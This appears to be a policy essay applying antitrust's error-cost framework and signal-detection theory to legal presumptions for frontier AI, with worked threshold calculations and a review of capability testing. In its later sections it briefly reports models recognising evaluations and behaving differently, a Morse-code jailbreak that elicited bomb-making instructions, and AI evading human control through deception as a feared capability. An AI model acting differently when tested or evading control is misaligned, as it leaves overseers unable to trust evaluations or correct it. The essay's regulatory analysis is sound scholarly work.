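# Using antitrust's error-cost framework to set legal presumptions for frontier AI

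## The error-cost framework and the AI rules it could inform

The error-cost framework is a method for choosing legal rules when the people who apply them will sometimes be wrong. Lawyers and economists in the United States developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for antitrust, the body of law (called competition law in Europe) that stops firms from fixing prices together, merging into monopolies or shutting out rivals by unfair means. Someone using the framework compares rules by the mistakes each would produce and how serious those mistakes would be. Governments now face a similar choice over the most capable AI models. They have to allow or restrict a model before anyone knows how much harm it would do, and a mistake in either direction can be serious.

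### Why antitrust courts make mistakes

Judges in antitrust cases usually know what a firm did, but it is harder to tell whether the firm hurt consumers or only its rivals. Price cuts are the clearest example. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until a competitor fails and then raises its prices, but competition is also supposed to lower prices. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, explains that a price cut may therefore be either an abuse or the hallmark of a competitive market. Other kinds of exclusion raise the same difficulty. The appeals court in the 2001 *Microsoft* case, which Manne quotes in *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020), observed that the unlawful ways of excluding a rival are as varied as the lawful ways of competing with one.

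*The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) gives an example from the music business. Two American societies, ASCAP and BMI, sold blanket licences covering the work of almost all composers. This could be seen as price fixing among nearly all the rivals in a market, but it also spared music users thousands of separate negotiations. The Supreme Court thought the matter too complex for outright condemnation and called for a full inquiry. An appeals court then found that the licences did not restrain competition. In a separate suit, a trial judge found the licence unlawful, but a higher court reversed that ruling.

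Easterbrook attributed such confusion to ignorance. A firm often keeps a practice because it works, without knowing why. Competitors who lose business to it sue, and the judge knows less about the trade than either side. Economists may need years to find the explanation that would have cleared the defendant. Easterbrook doubted that twelve economists would agree on whether a given practice was good for consumers, even with all the data and an unlimited computer budget.

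### From Posner to Easterbrook

The framework began outside antitrust. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, treated legal procedure as an effort to minimise the sum of the social cost of wrong decisions and the direct cost of running the system, such as the time of lawyers, judges and litigants. He calculated the cost of error as the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. In one of his applications, a government agency revokes a licence, and whether the holder should get a full, trial-type hearing depends on how far the hearing would lower the chance of a mistake, how much a mistaken revocation would cost, and how much the hearing itself would cost. Spending a dollar on procedure to save 99 cents' worth of error makes no sense. Posner admitted that the answers would rarely be better than "crude approximations" but thought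 the exercise worthwhile.

A year later Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, separated the two kinds of error. Their loss function, which Manne quotes, adds the loss from activities that society wants to prevent, the loss from desirable activities that the law deters by accident, and the cost of making and enforcing rules. They were interested in how precise a rule should be. As technology changes, legislators must rewrite a precise rule more often than a general standard.

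This reasoning entered antitrust through work on predatory pricing. In 1975 Areeda and Turner proposed a test that compared a firm's prices with its costs. They did not describe their arguments as a comparison of the two errors, but according to *Classic Papers on Predatory Pricing*, the arguments can easily be restated that way. Joskow and Klevorick made the comparison explicit in 1979. They advised choosing the policy with the lowest sum of expected error costs and implementation costs for the market in question, and they warned that no single rule would be best for every market. Similarly, a presumption that suits one class of AI model may not suit another.

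Easterbrook then extended the approach to the whole of antitrust. In his formulation the legal system should minimise the total of three costs: harmful practices that escape condemnation, beneficial practices that courts condemn or deter, and the system itself. Written as a sum, the quantity to minimise is

total cost of a rule = cost of false acquittals + cost of false convictions + administrative costs

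A false acquittal (a false negative or Type II error) allows harmful conduct. A false conviction (a false positive or Type I error) stops harmless conduct. Administrative costs include the expense of gathering evidence, complying with the rule and holding trials. The two error terms also include effects on firms that never appear in court. Baker points out in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015) that a ruling changes what other businesses are willing to do, sometimes in other industries.

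Antitrust has two main ways of deciding cases, and the error-cost framework explains why it needs both. Under a per se rule, a court condemns a whole category of conduct, such as a bare agreement between rivals to fix prices, without examining the effects in the particular case. This condemns some harmless agreements, but examining each one would cost more and let too many cartels escape. Under the rule of reason, the court asks whether the particular conduct harms competition on balance. Easterbrook thought this inquiry was so open-ended that it gave judges little guidance, and he wanted simple presumptions to screen out most cases before a court reached it.

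Easterbrook also argued that presumptions should favour errors that excuse questionable conduct, chiefly because he expected competition to erode a wrongly tolerated monopoly. The three-cost sum does not depend on this claim about markets and courts. Manne, who is sympathetic to the claim, describes it as a further premise and concedes that it is controversial. Baker rejects it, yet calls the underlying decision theory "a neutral economic tool". Easterbrook's own article also supports separating the two. He accepted the per se rule against cartels because almost all cartels do harm, and he wrote that rules for mostly beneficial conduct should have the same structure but favour allowing it. A regulator can therefore apply the three-cost sum to AI without adopting Easterbrook's preference for permissive errors. Whether AI rules should err towards allowing or restricting depends on facts about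 AI models, which may differ a good deal from the facts about monopolies.

### Presumptions, burdens and standards of proof

A legal system acts on its view of the two errors mainly through three devices, and Posner's discussion of fatal accidents illustrates all of them. Suppose a driver kills a pedestrian with no other witnesses. Some American states at the time required accident victims to prove that they had been careful. A dead pedestrian cannot testify, so a strict reading of the rule would have defeated many deserving claims. Courts instead assumed that the victim had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise.

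That assumption is a *presumption*, which the law treats as true until someone proves the contrary. This one is rebuttable, because the driver may try to prove that the pedestrian was careless. The driver now has the *burden of proof* on that point, and so must produce evidence and persuade the court, and risks losing if the evidence is unclear. The *standard of proof* is how persuasive the evidence has to be. In most civil cases, a claim need only be more than 50 per cent likely to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

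Posner thought the presumption would be an improvement if drivers in such accidents are at fault more often than their victims, and a mistake if victims are more often at fault. His reasoning depends on a base rate, which is how often something occurs in a whole category, before anyone looks at the individual case.

Raising or lowering the standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both at once requires better evidence. Posner illustrated the tradeoff with criminal trials, where a standard so high that no innocent person could ever be convicted would also free every guilty one.

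Arguments over new technology often conflate the burden of proof with the standard of proof. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, separates the two by comparing versions of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is settled. The 1992 Rio Declaration doesn't specify who must prove what. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, signed by scientists, lawyers and activists, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. A stricter version from 2002 also sets the standard, requiring the activity to wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this means certainty, which is more than any criminal court requires. A legislator could place the burden on AI developers but require them to show only that safety is more likely than not.

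### Frontier models and the ways to restrict them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators have preferred to use the amount of computation spent on training, which is easier to measure. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and California reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training computation can be a poor guide to danger, however, and *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

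These laws respond to worries about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. They define frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities, because many precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a model does. For the same reason, they advise regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to warrant regulation. Like antitrust's per se rule, this presumption applies to a whole category and will catch some harmless members. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to law, objects to this kind of starting point, arguing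 that treating AI as inherently dangerous discounts benefits nobody can yet foresee.

A government that decides to intervene can choose from several measures. The lightest is a reporting rule, which requires a developer to tell a regulator what it is training and what the model can do. A testing rule requires the developer to look for dangerous capabilities, perhaps with outside experts. Safeguards change the model itself, for example through further training that makes it more likely to refuse risky instructions. A limited release gives access only to chosen users. The strictest measure is to keep a model off the market or order its withdrawal. These measures can apply at different times. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, sets out a scheme that would require developers to get approval before building the highest-risk models and again before deploying them.

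Limited release is a middle option between allowing and blocking a model's release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing a new model publicly with releasing it only to cyber defenders, which leaves attackers one generation behind. Releasing to defenders first was the better choice across the whole range of costs the paper examined. The inputs came from a panel of language models used in place of experts, so the result is better evidence that limited release is worth considering than of how much it would achieve.

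### The four outcomes

Allowing a model with a dangerous capability is not always a mistake. The model may be able to help with a cyberattack but never do serious harm, because its safeguards hold or nobody misuses it. When counting errors, this section therefore treats a model as dangerous if allowing it would lead to serious harm that the restriction under discussion would prevent, and as harmless otherwise. This gives four possibilities.

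| Decision | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | False acquittal: serious harm follows that a restriction would have prevented | Correct decision: the public gets the benefits |
| Restrict | Correct decision: the restriction prevents the harm, at the price of some benefits | False conviction: the public loses benefits and gains no protection |

Kaivanto stresses that the cost of a mistaken intervention can't be estimated without specifying the intervention. Requiring a report on a harmless model wastes some staff time, while withdrawing the same model takes it away from everyone who relies on it. A restriction can also create new dangers, which Kaivanto counts as costs of intervening whether or not the model was dangerous. For example, if network defenders were using a model to find and repair security flaws, withdrawing it would leave those flaws open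 for longer.

### Why both errors are hard to see

Officials who keep a model off the market will not find out what it would have done there. If it was harmless, there will be no record of safe use to show they were wrong, and nobody can name the people it would have helped. They still have the laboratory tests, but those had already failed to settle whether the model was safe.

An allowed model builds up a record, but a record without disasters is hard to interpret. One would expect a year without a disaster from a harmless model, but also from a dangerous one whose worst abilities no malicious user has yet discovered. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that techniques invented after release can add to a model's capabilities. Developers sometimes respond to such worries with a safety case, a structured argument that a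 system is safe enough for a given use. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may give a false sense of safety about rare, severe failures. Even when harm does occur, calling the decision to allow the model a false acquittal requires showing that a restriction would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the attacker could have done the same damage with another model.

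Antitrust courts have faced a version of this problem for decades. Easterbrook noted that appeals courts reversed 17.3 per cent of civil antitrust cases in 1983, and supposed that undetected economic errors were far more common. He also observed that a ban can suppress the evidence against it, because once courts have condemned a practice, a firm facing a lawsuit will usually deny having engaged in it, and judges don't hear why it might have been useful.

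Baker uses a parking example to show why counting wrong verdicts is not enough to judge a legal rule. If the penalty for parking beside a fire hydrant is severe enough, no one will do it. There will be no trials and no wrongful convictions, but a doctor who might have stopped there and saved a life will drive on. Without any enforcement, there will also be no trials, but cars will block the hydrants. A severe AI rule could likewise appear free of error if it led developers to abandon useful models before any official had to decide on them.

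False convictions are harder to detect than false acquittals, however. A catastrophe may reveal a false acquittal overnight. A false conviction stays hidden while the restriction is total, and some evidence of it can emerge only if the restriction is partial, such as a limited release.

### How far anyone has applied the framework to AI

Very little published work applies antitrust's error-cost framework directly to frontier AI. Most writing on antitrust and AI safety is instead about whether antitrust law prevents AI companies from cooperating on safety. An article on the legal site Lawfare, for example, suggests that Congress could protect such cooperation from liability. Other work uses parts of the error-cost reasoning without applying it to antitrust. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that people differ in how many needless audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous company.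 *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing a developer should do from the ratio of the cost of deploying an unsafe model to the cost of an unnecessary delay.

ICLE's law-and-economics approach comes close to an error-cost argument. In comments to the White House science office, it recommends "strategic forbearance" because a government that waits can still write a better rule later. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which put off detailed passenger safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident came first, while the aviation regulator kept licensing launches. The comparison works best when society can absorb the first serious incident. If the first incident with an AI model could be a catastrophe, waiting also closes off options.

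The closest application is Kaivanto's, which uses signal detection theory, a statistical account of how to tell a real signal from noise, rather than antitrust. In this model, a regulator gives an innovation a red, amber or green light. Red is best when wrongly blocking the innovation has a small expected cost relative to wrongly allowing it, green when that relative cost is large, and amber, meaning wait and monitor, in between. The more reliably scientists can distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones, the wider the amber range. If they cannot distinguish them at all, any difference between the two expected costs makes either red or green the best choice.

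Kaivanto doubts, though, that anyone can supply the numbers for general-purpose models, because their uses are so open-ended that no regulator could list every possible intervention and the cost of getting each one wrong. This is a serious objection to any claim of precision, but a weaker one to using the framework to organise a decision, which Kaivanto also sees as the main value of the signal-detection model. A regulator without reliable figures must still allow or restrict an AI model, and either choice implies some judgement about which mistake would be worse.

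## Calculating when a presumption should favour restriction

A regulator can express that judgement as the cost ratio R, which is the cost of a false acquittal divided by the cost of a false conviction. If wrongly allowing a model would do twenty times as much damage as wrongly restricting one, R is 20. The regulator also needs to know how likely the model is to be dangerous.

### The probability threshold

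Call that probability p, and measure every cost in units of one false conviction. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the model is a mistake with probability p, and the mistake costs R, so the expected cost of allowing it is pR. Restricting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of 1. Restriction is therefore the cheaper choice when

pR > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + R)

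If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent when R is 9 and to 1 per cent when R is 99. When R is 99, the regulator should restrict even a model that has a 98 per cent chance of being harmless. When a false conviction is the worse error, the threshold rises above 50 per cent. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation. In that case, a false negative is half as bad as a false positive, so the threshold is two-thirds.

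Lawyers and doctors used this rule long before anyone applied it to AI. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a legal version, Kaplan's formula, under which a court convicts when the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model of the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* states the rule in odds, so that a developer deploys a model if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to R. If the odds start even and R is 100, the developer needs evidence that cuts them by a factor of 100.

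In practice some correct decisions also do harm, because restricting a dangerous model deprives the public of whatever good it would have done. Suppose a restriction does one unit of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. The restriction is then worthwhile when pR > 1, so the threshold becomes 1/R. When R is 20, the threshold rises only from 4.8 to 5 per cent, but when R is 2, it rises from 33 to 50 per cent. The simpler formula is therefore safe enough when one error is much worse than the other, but not when the two are similarly harmful.

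### Easterbrook's 5 and 10 per cent

Before anyone has examined a particular model, the best available estimate of p is the base rate for models of its kind. Easterbrook showed how much the base rate matters with an example about tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also buy another. Suppose that 5 per cent of tying arrangements are harmful and that courts decide 10 per cent of cases wrongly. Out of 1,000 arrangements, the courts condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 beneficial ones, so they stop about twice as many good arrangements as bad ones.

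Easterbrook concluded that it would be better to change the presumption than to run this risk, but the count alone doesn't establish that. Losing 95 good arrangements to stop 45 bad ones does net harm only if a bad one does less than about 2.1 times as much damage as the loss of a good one. Easterbrook had separate reasons for thinking the damage small. He expected competition to erode monopolies, and he argued that a monopoly causes a loss only on the output it holds back, whereas a beneficial practice can cut the cost of every unit a firm makes. Both reasons are claims about markets, and a legislator can't simply assume they hold for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

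### The same example with 100 AI models

Suppose 5 of 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test misclassifies 10 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A regulator could follow any of three policies.

- *Allow every model.* This produces five false acquittals, at a total cost of 5R.
- *Restrict every model.* This produces 95 false convictions, at a total cost of 95.
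- *Test every model and restrict those that fail.* On average the test passes half a dangerous model and fails 9.5 harmless ones, at a total cost of 9.5 + 0.5R.

| R | Allow all | Restrict all | Test each | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 10 | Allow all |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 14.5 | Test each |
| 19 | 95 | 95 | 19 | Test each |
| 100 | 500 | 95 | 59.5 | Test each |
| 500 | 2,500 | 95 | 259.5 | Restrict all |

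Testing costs less than allowing everything when 4.5R exceeds 9.5, or R is above about 2.1. It costs less than restricting everything when 0.5R is below 85.5, or R is below 171. The regulator therefore only needs to know that R lies between these two values. Someone who estimates R at 5 and someone who estimates it at 150 should both prefer testing.

The limits follow from how likely a model is to be dangerous given its test result. Of the 14 models that fail on average, 4.5 are dangerous, so a model that fails has a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous. Of the 86 that pass, 0.5 are dangerous on average, a chance of about 0.6 per cent. When R is below 2.1, the probability threshold is above 32 per cent, so even a failed test does not justify restriction. When R is above 171, the threshold is below 0.6 per cent, so even a pass does not justify allowing the model.

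A presumption still matters between those limits, because some models will arrive untested and some test results will be inconclusive. Without a usable result, the choice is between allowing all such models and restricting them all, and the two policies have equal error costs when R is 19. In this example, the presumption should favour restriction until a model passes the test if R is above 19, and release until it fails if R is below 19. Salop similarly argues in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* that presumptions matter in antitrust because courts decide with imperfect information.

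### How the limits move

The two limits are calculated from the odds against a model being dangerous, which are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the test's likelihood ratio, which is 9. Kaplow (2024) defines a likelihood ratio as the strength of information in favour of one hypothesis over another. Here, a dangerous model is nine times as likely as a harmless one to fail the test (90 per cent against 10 per cent), and a harmless model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass. The lower limit is 19 divided by 9, and the upper limit is 19 multiplied by 9.

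Doctors use the same calculation to decide when a diagnostic test is worth doing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a doctor should neither test nor treat if tuberculosis is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment, and should treat without testing if it is so likely that even a negative result would not rule treatment out. The doctor should order the test and follow its result only if the probability lies between these points, and even then an expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing.

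The table below changes one feature of the AI example at a time.

| Change to the example | Testing is best when R is between |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 and 171 |
| Each test costs a tenth of a false conviction | 4.3 and 151 |
| 1 per cent of models are dangerous | 11 and 891 |
| 20 per cent of models are dangerous | 0.4 and 36 |
| The test misses only 1 per cent of dangerous models | 1.9 and 1,710 |
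| The test fails only 1 per cent of harmless models | 0.2 and 188 |
| The test fails 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of harmless ones | 17.9 and 28.5 |

If testing has a cost, the range of R in which it is the best policy narrows from both ends. In this example the range disappears when each test costs 0.76 times as much as a false conviction, and beyond that point the regulator should choose between the two blanket policies. A lower base rate shifts the whole range upwards, because only a more serious harm justifies burdening so many developers of harmless models, and a higher base rate shifts it down. If a fifth of all models were dangerous, a blanket restriction would have the lowest total cost at any R above 36.

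Improving the test widens the range, but which improvement is worth making depends on R. Reducing missed dangers mostly raises the upper limit, which helps a regulator who would otherwise restrict everything, while reducing false alarms mostly lowers the lower limit, which helps one who would otherwise allow everything.

The last row of the table uses figures from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which warns against judging a test by how often it elicits harmful behaviour from a model. The poor test in that row elicits such behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models, as the original test does, but also from most harmless ones. Its result therefore does little to help the regulator tell the two apart, and the test is worth using only in a narrow range.

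### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

Real tests seldom give a plain pass or fail. An AI model might complete 30 or 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and someone has to decide what score is too high. Kaivanto's model of AI governance centres on this choice of cut-off.

The model begins with a matrix of four costs, one for each combination of a decision and the truth about the innovation. Correct decisions may have costs too, so the model uses how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one, given that truth. Kaivanto illustrates this with the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The phase-out caused those harms whether or not CFCs were to blame for the ozone loss. The harms therefore weaken the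 case for acting, because they raise the cost of intervening by mistake and reduce the gain from intervening correctly.

The calculation also depends on how well the evidence separates harmful innovations from harmless ones. Kaivanto assumes that the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve centred higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of zero, the test is no better than a coin toss. A randomly chosen harmful innovation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 56 per cent of the time when d′ is 0.2, 76 per cent when it is 1 and 92 per cent when it is 2. The 10 per cent error rates in the example of 100 models correspond to a d′ of about 2.6, with the cut-off midway between the two centres.

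Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones. Every score has its own likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dangerous models produce that score than harmless models do. Expected costs are lowest when the regulator puts the cut-off at the score where

likelihood ratio = (share harmless ÷ share dangerous) × (extra cost of wrongly restricting ÷ extra cost of wrongly allowing)

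If the base rate is 5 per cent and correct decisions cause no loss, the right-hand side is 19/R. This is equivalent to applying the 1/(1 + R) threshold to the probability of danger given the test result. If R is 19, the best cut-off lies midway between the curves. If R is 190, the regulator should restrict any model whose score is at least a tenth as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. With a d′ of 1, this rule catches nearly all the dangerous models but restricts 96 per cent of the harmless ones. With a d′ of 2, it catches 98 per cent of the dangerous models and restricts 56 per cent of the harmless ones.

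Scientists usually set their cut-offs by convention to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, whatever the consequences of missing a real effect. With a d′ of 1, a regulator who borrowed this convention would catch only 26 per cent of dangerous models. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between scientific habit and the needs of policy.

### The red, amber and green zones

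As R grows, the best cut-off falls. In the red zone, it is so low that almost any score would lead to restriction, so there is no reason to wait for the test. In the green zone, it is so high that almost no score would lead to restriction. In the amber zone between them, the test result can still change the decision.

Kaivanto draws the boundaries by plotting the share of harmful innovations that a cut-off catches against the share of harmless ones that it restricts. One corner of the plot represents restricting everything, and the opposite corner represents restricting nothing. A solution counts as red or green if it lies very close to one of these corners (within 0.004 in the paper's illustrations). Kaivanto gives no figures for how unequal the costs must be for a solution to fall that close, but they can be calculated from the formula. The second column below compares expected costs, meaning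 the cost of each error multiplied by the share of models it could affect. The other columns convert this into values of R for a 5 per cent base rate.

| d′ | Ratio of expected costs needed to leave amber | Red when R is above | Green when R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.75 to 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 1 | 23 to 1 | 440 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1,500 to 1 | 28,000 | 0.01 |

A modest difference between the expected costs is enough to justify a presumption if the test is very weak, but hardly any plausible difference is enough if the test is good. The boundaries also depend on what distance from the corner we choose to count as close enough. If that distance were 0.05 instead of 0.004, a cost ratio of about 8.5 to 1 would be enough at a d′ of 1.

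The pass-or-fail test in the earlier example stopped being useful at an R of 171, but a test of similar power stays in Kaivanto's amber zone far beyond that because Kaivanto's regulator can move the cut-off. At an R of 500, restricting all 100 models costs 95 and relying on the pass-or-fail result costs 259.5. A regulator who saw the scores could set a much stricter cut-off. The best one would still clear about half of the harmless models and let through only about one in 190 dangerous models, for a total cost of about 60. A regulator with a high R therefore has good reason to require developers to submit scores, not just a pass-or-fail result based on a cut-off the developer chose.

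Kaivanto calls amber a policy of waiting and monitoring. The formula implies only that the regulator should look at the evidence before deciding. It doesn't specify whether the public should have access to the model in the meantime. Kaivanto's practical suggestion is the regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale under a regulator's supervision. These limits keep error costs low, so the decision stays in the amber zone while the regulator learns more. But Kaivanto's doubts about estimating error costs for general-purpose models apply here too, which leaves sandboxes only for specific applications of AI. A limited release of a frontier model resembles a sandbox in some ways, but the same doubts apply to it.

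### A separate calculation for each restriction

A model has no single R because, as Kaivanto stresses, the cost of each error depends on the intervention. Suppose that a short delay to a harmless model costs 1 unit and permanent withdrawal costs 100. If the model is dangerous, the delay prevents 500 units of harm by giving defenders time to prepare, and withdrawal prevents 2,000.

R is then 500 for the delay and 20 for the withdrawal. The delay is better than doing nothing once the probability of danger exceeds 0.2 per cent, and the withdrawal is better than doing nothing once it exceeds 4.8 per cent. At a probability of 1 per cent, the regulator should delay the model but not withdraw it.

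Passing the threshold shows only that a restriction is better than none. At 5 per cent both restrictions pass, but the delay has an expected net benefit of about 24 units and withdrawal only 5. Withdrawal becomes better than the delay at about 6.2 per cent. Kaivanto therefore ends with a cost-benefit comparison of all the interventions that pass. Combinations need their own estimates, because the effect of two restrictions together may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

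Stricter restrictions therefore require a higher probability of danger. A legislator could presume that every model above some level of capability needs a report or a short delay, but that none should be withdrawn without specific evidence against it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

All these calculations treat p and R as independent, but a very capable model may be both more likely to be dangerous and more harmful if it is. *The threshold model revisited* recognises the same problem in medicine, where the probability of a disease and the value of treating it are not always independent. Suppose half of all models have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and an R of 2, while the other half have a 9 per cent chance and an R of 28. The average probability is 5 per cent and the average R is 15, which gives a threshold of 6.25 per cent, so a regulator working from averages would allow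 them all. Yet the expected error cost per model is 1.27 if they are all allowed and 0.95 if they are all restricted. This is because most of the dangerous models belong to the more harmful half, so the average R among dangerous models is about 25. Separate presumptions for the two groups would reduce the expected error cost further.

An expected cost also treats a certain loss of one unit as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million. Many people would not treat these as equal if the larger loss were a catastrophe. Some would refuse to accept any risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. In the formula, this makes R infinite, so every model with any chance of being dangerous must be restricted. Kaivanto excludes infinite costs because they make comparison impossible, and concedes that interest groups will contest the finite ones. *Synthetic futures and competition law* argues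 that new general-purpose technologies change so quickly, and have so many uses, that competition authorities should rely on the precautionary principle instead of expected costs. An authority that takes precautions must still decide how much to give up for them.

Decision-makers often don't behave as the formula recommends. de Rooij and colleagues found that calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and of its treatment put the threshold for treating at about 2 to 3 per cent, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent. The calculated thresholds imply an R between 32 and 49, and the doctors' thresholds imply an R between 1 and 4. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent. If officials feel the same way about banning a useful model, their stated thresholds will be higher than their own estimates of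 harm would justify. A regulator can check for this by calculating the R that a proposed threshold implies and asking whether anyone would defend that value.

Finally, the example of 100 models assumes that developers do not respond to the rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that AI companies know things about their training data and methods that a regulator does not, and treats regulation as a problem of designing rules that still work when companies use that advantage. If developers learned how to get half of all dangerous models through the test, testing would be the best policy only for R between 3.8 and 34, rather than between 2.1 and 171. A regulator with an R of 50 who still used the old error rates would keep testing when a blanket restriction had become the better policy.

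## Estimating how often models are dangerous and how well tests detect it

The example of 100 models assumed a 5 per cent base rate and a test that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. A real regulator has to estimate both numbers. Doctors can check a new test on patients whose disease they have already confirmed, but nobody has a collection of AI models known to be dangerous. The available evidence is indirect: how much computation went into training a model, how it performs on tests, how much it helps people in controlled studies, and what criminals have already done with AI.

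### Training compute

Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, not the properties of the resulting model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk but still recommend it as a first filter, because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early.

A compute threshold produces false acquittals when capable models fall below it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers, and existing thresholds do not count the computation done when a model is used. Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). ESM3,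 a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 has such capabilities anyway, because it could help with some stages of making a biological weapon.

Lowering the compute threshold would catch more of these models but would also produce many false convictions. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computation needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work such as spam detection and protein research. One academic experiment used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Compute is therefore better suited to triggering a light obligation, such as a duty to report, than a burdensome one.

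### Capability tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do under laboratory conditions, which Koessler and colleagues consider a better proxy for risk than compute. In one test, an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, called a cyber range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model completed the whole attack until April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

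Ten runs are so few that a model that can complete the attack one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all of them. About 30 runs would reduce that chance to 4 per cent. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of two models that failed all ten runs as below 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for such a result extends to 31 per cent. Their interval for GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice, is 3 to 56 per cent.

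Even with more runs, testers may not find the conditions under which a model behaves worst. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), written after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the conclusion and adds that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

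Several features of current testing make misses more likely:

- *Effort.* On the cyber range, raising the budget for each run from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Extra software also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that tools for planning and acting can raise a system's capability above that of the bare model.
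- *Test awareness.* Some models can recognise a test and behave differently. The 2026 Consensus describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 in which the model mentioned this possibility so often that the evaluator, Apollo Research, concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment.
- *Access.* Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out.

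Tests can also produce false convictions by making a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Finding out whether it helps such people requires a study of people using it.

### Studies of people using a model

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift. Uplift is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because a false acquittal requires harm that would not have happened without the model. However, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that safety evaluations rarely measure uplift.

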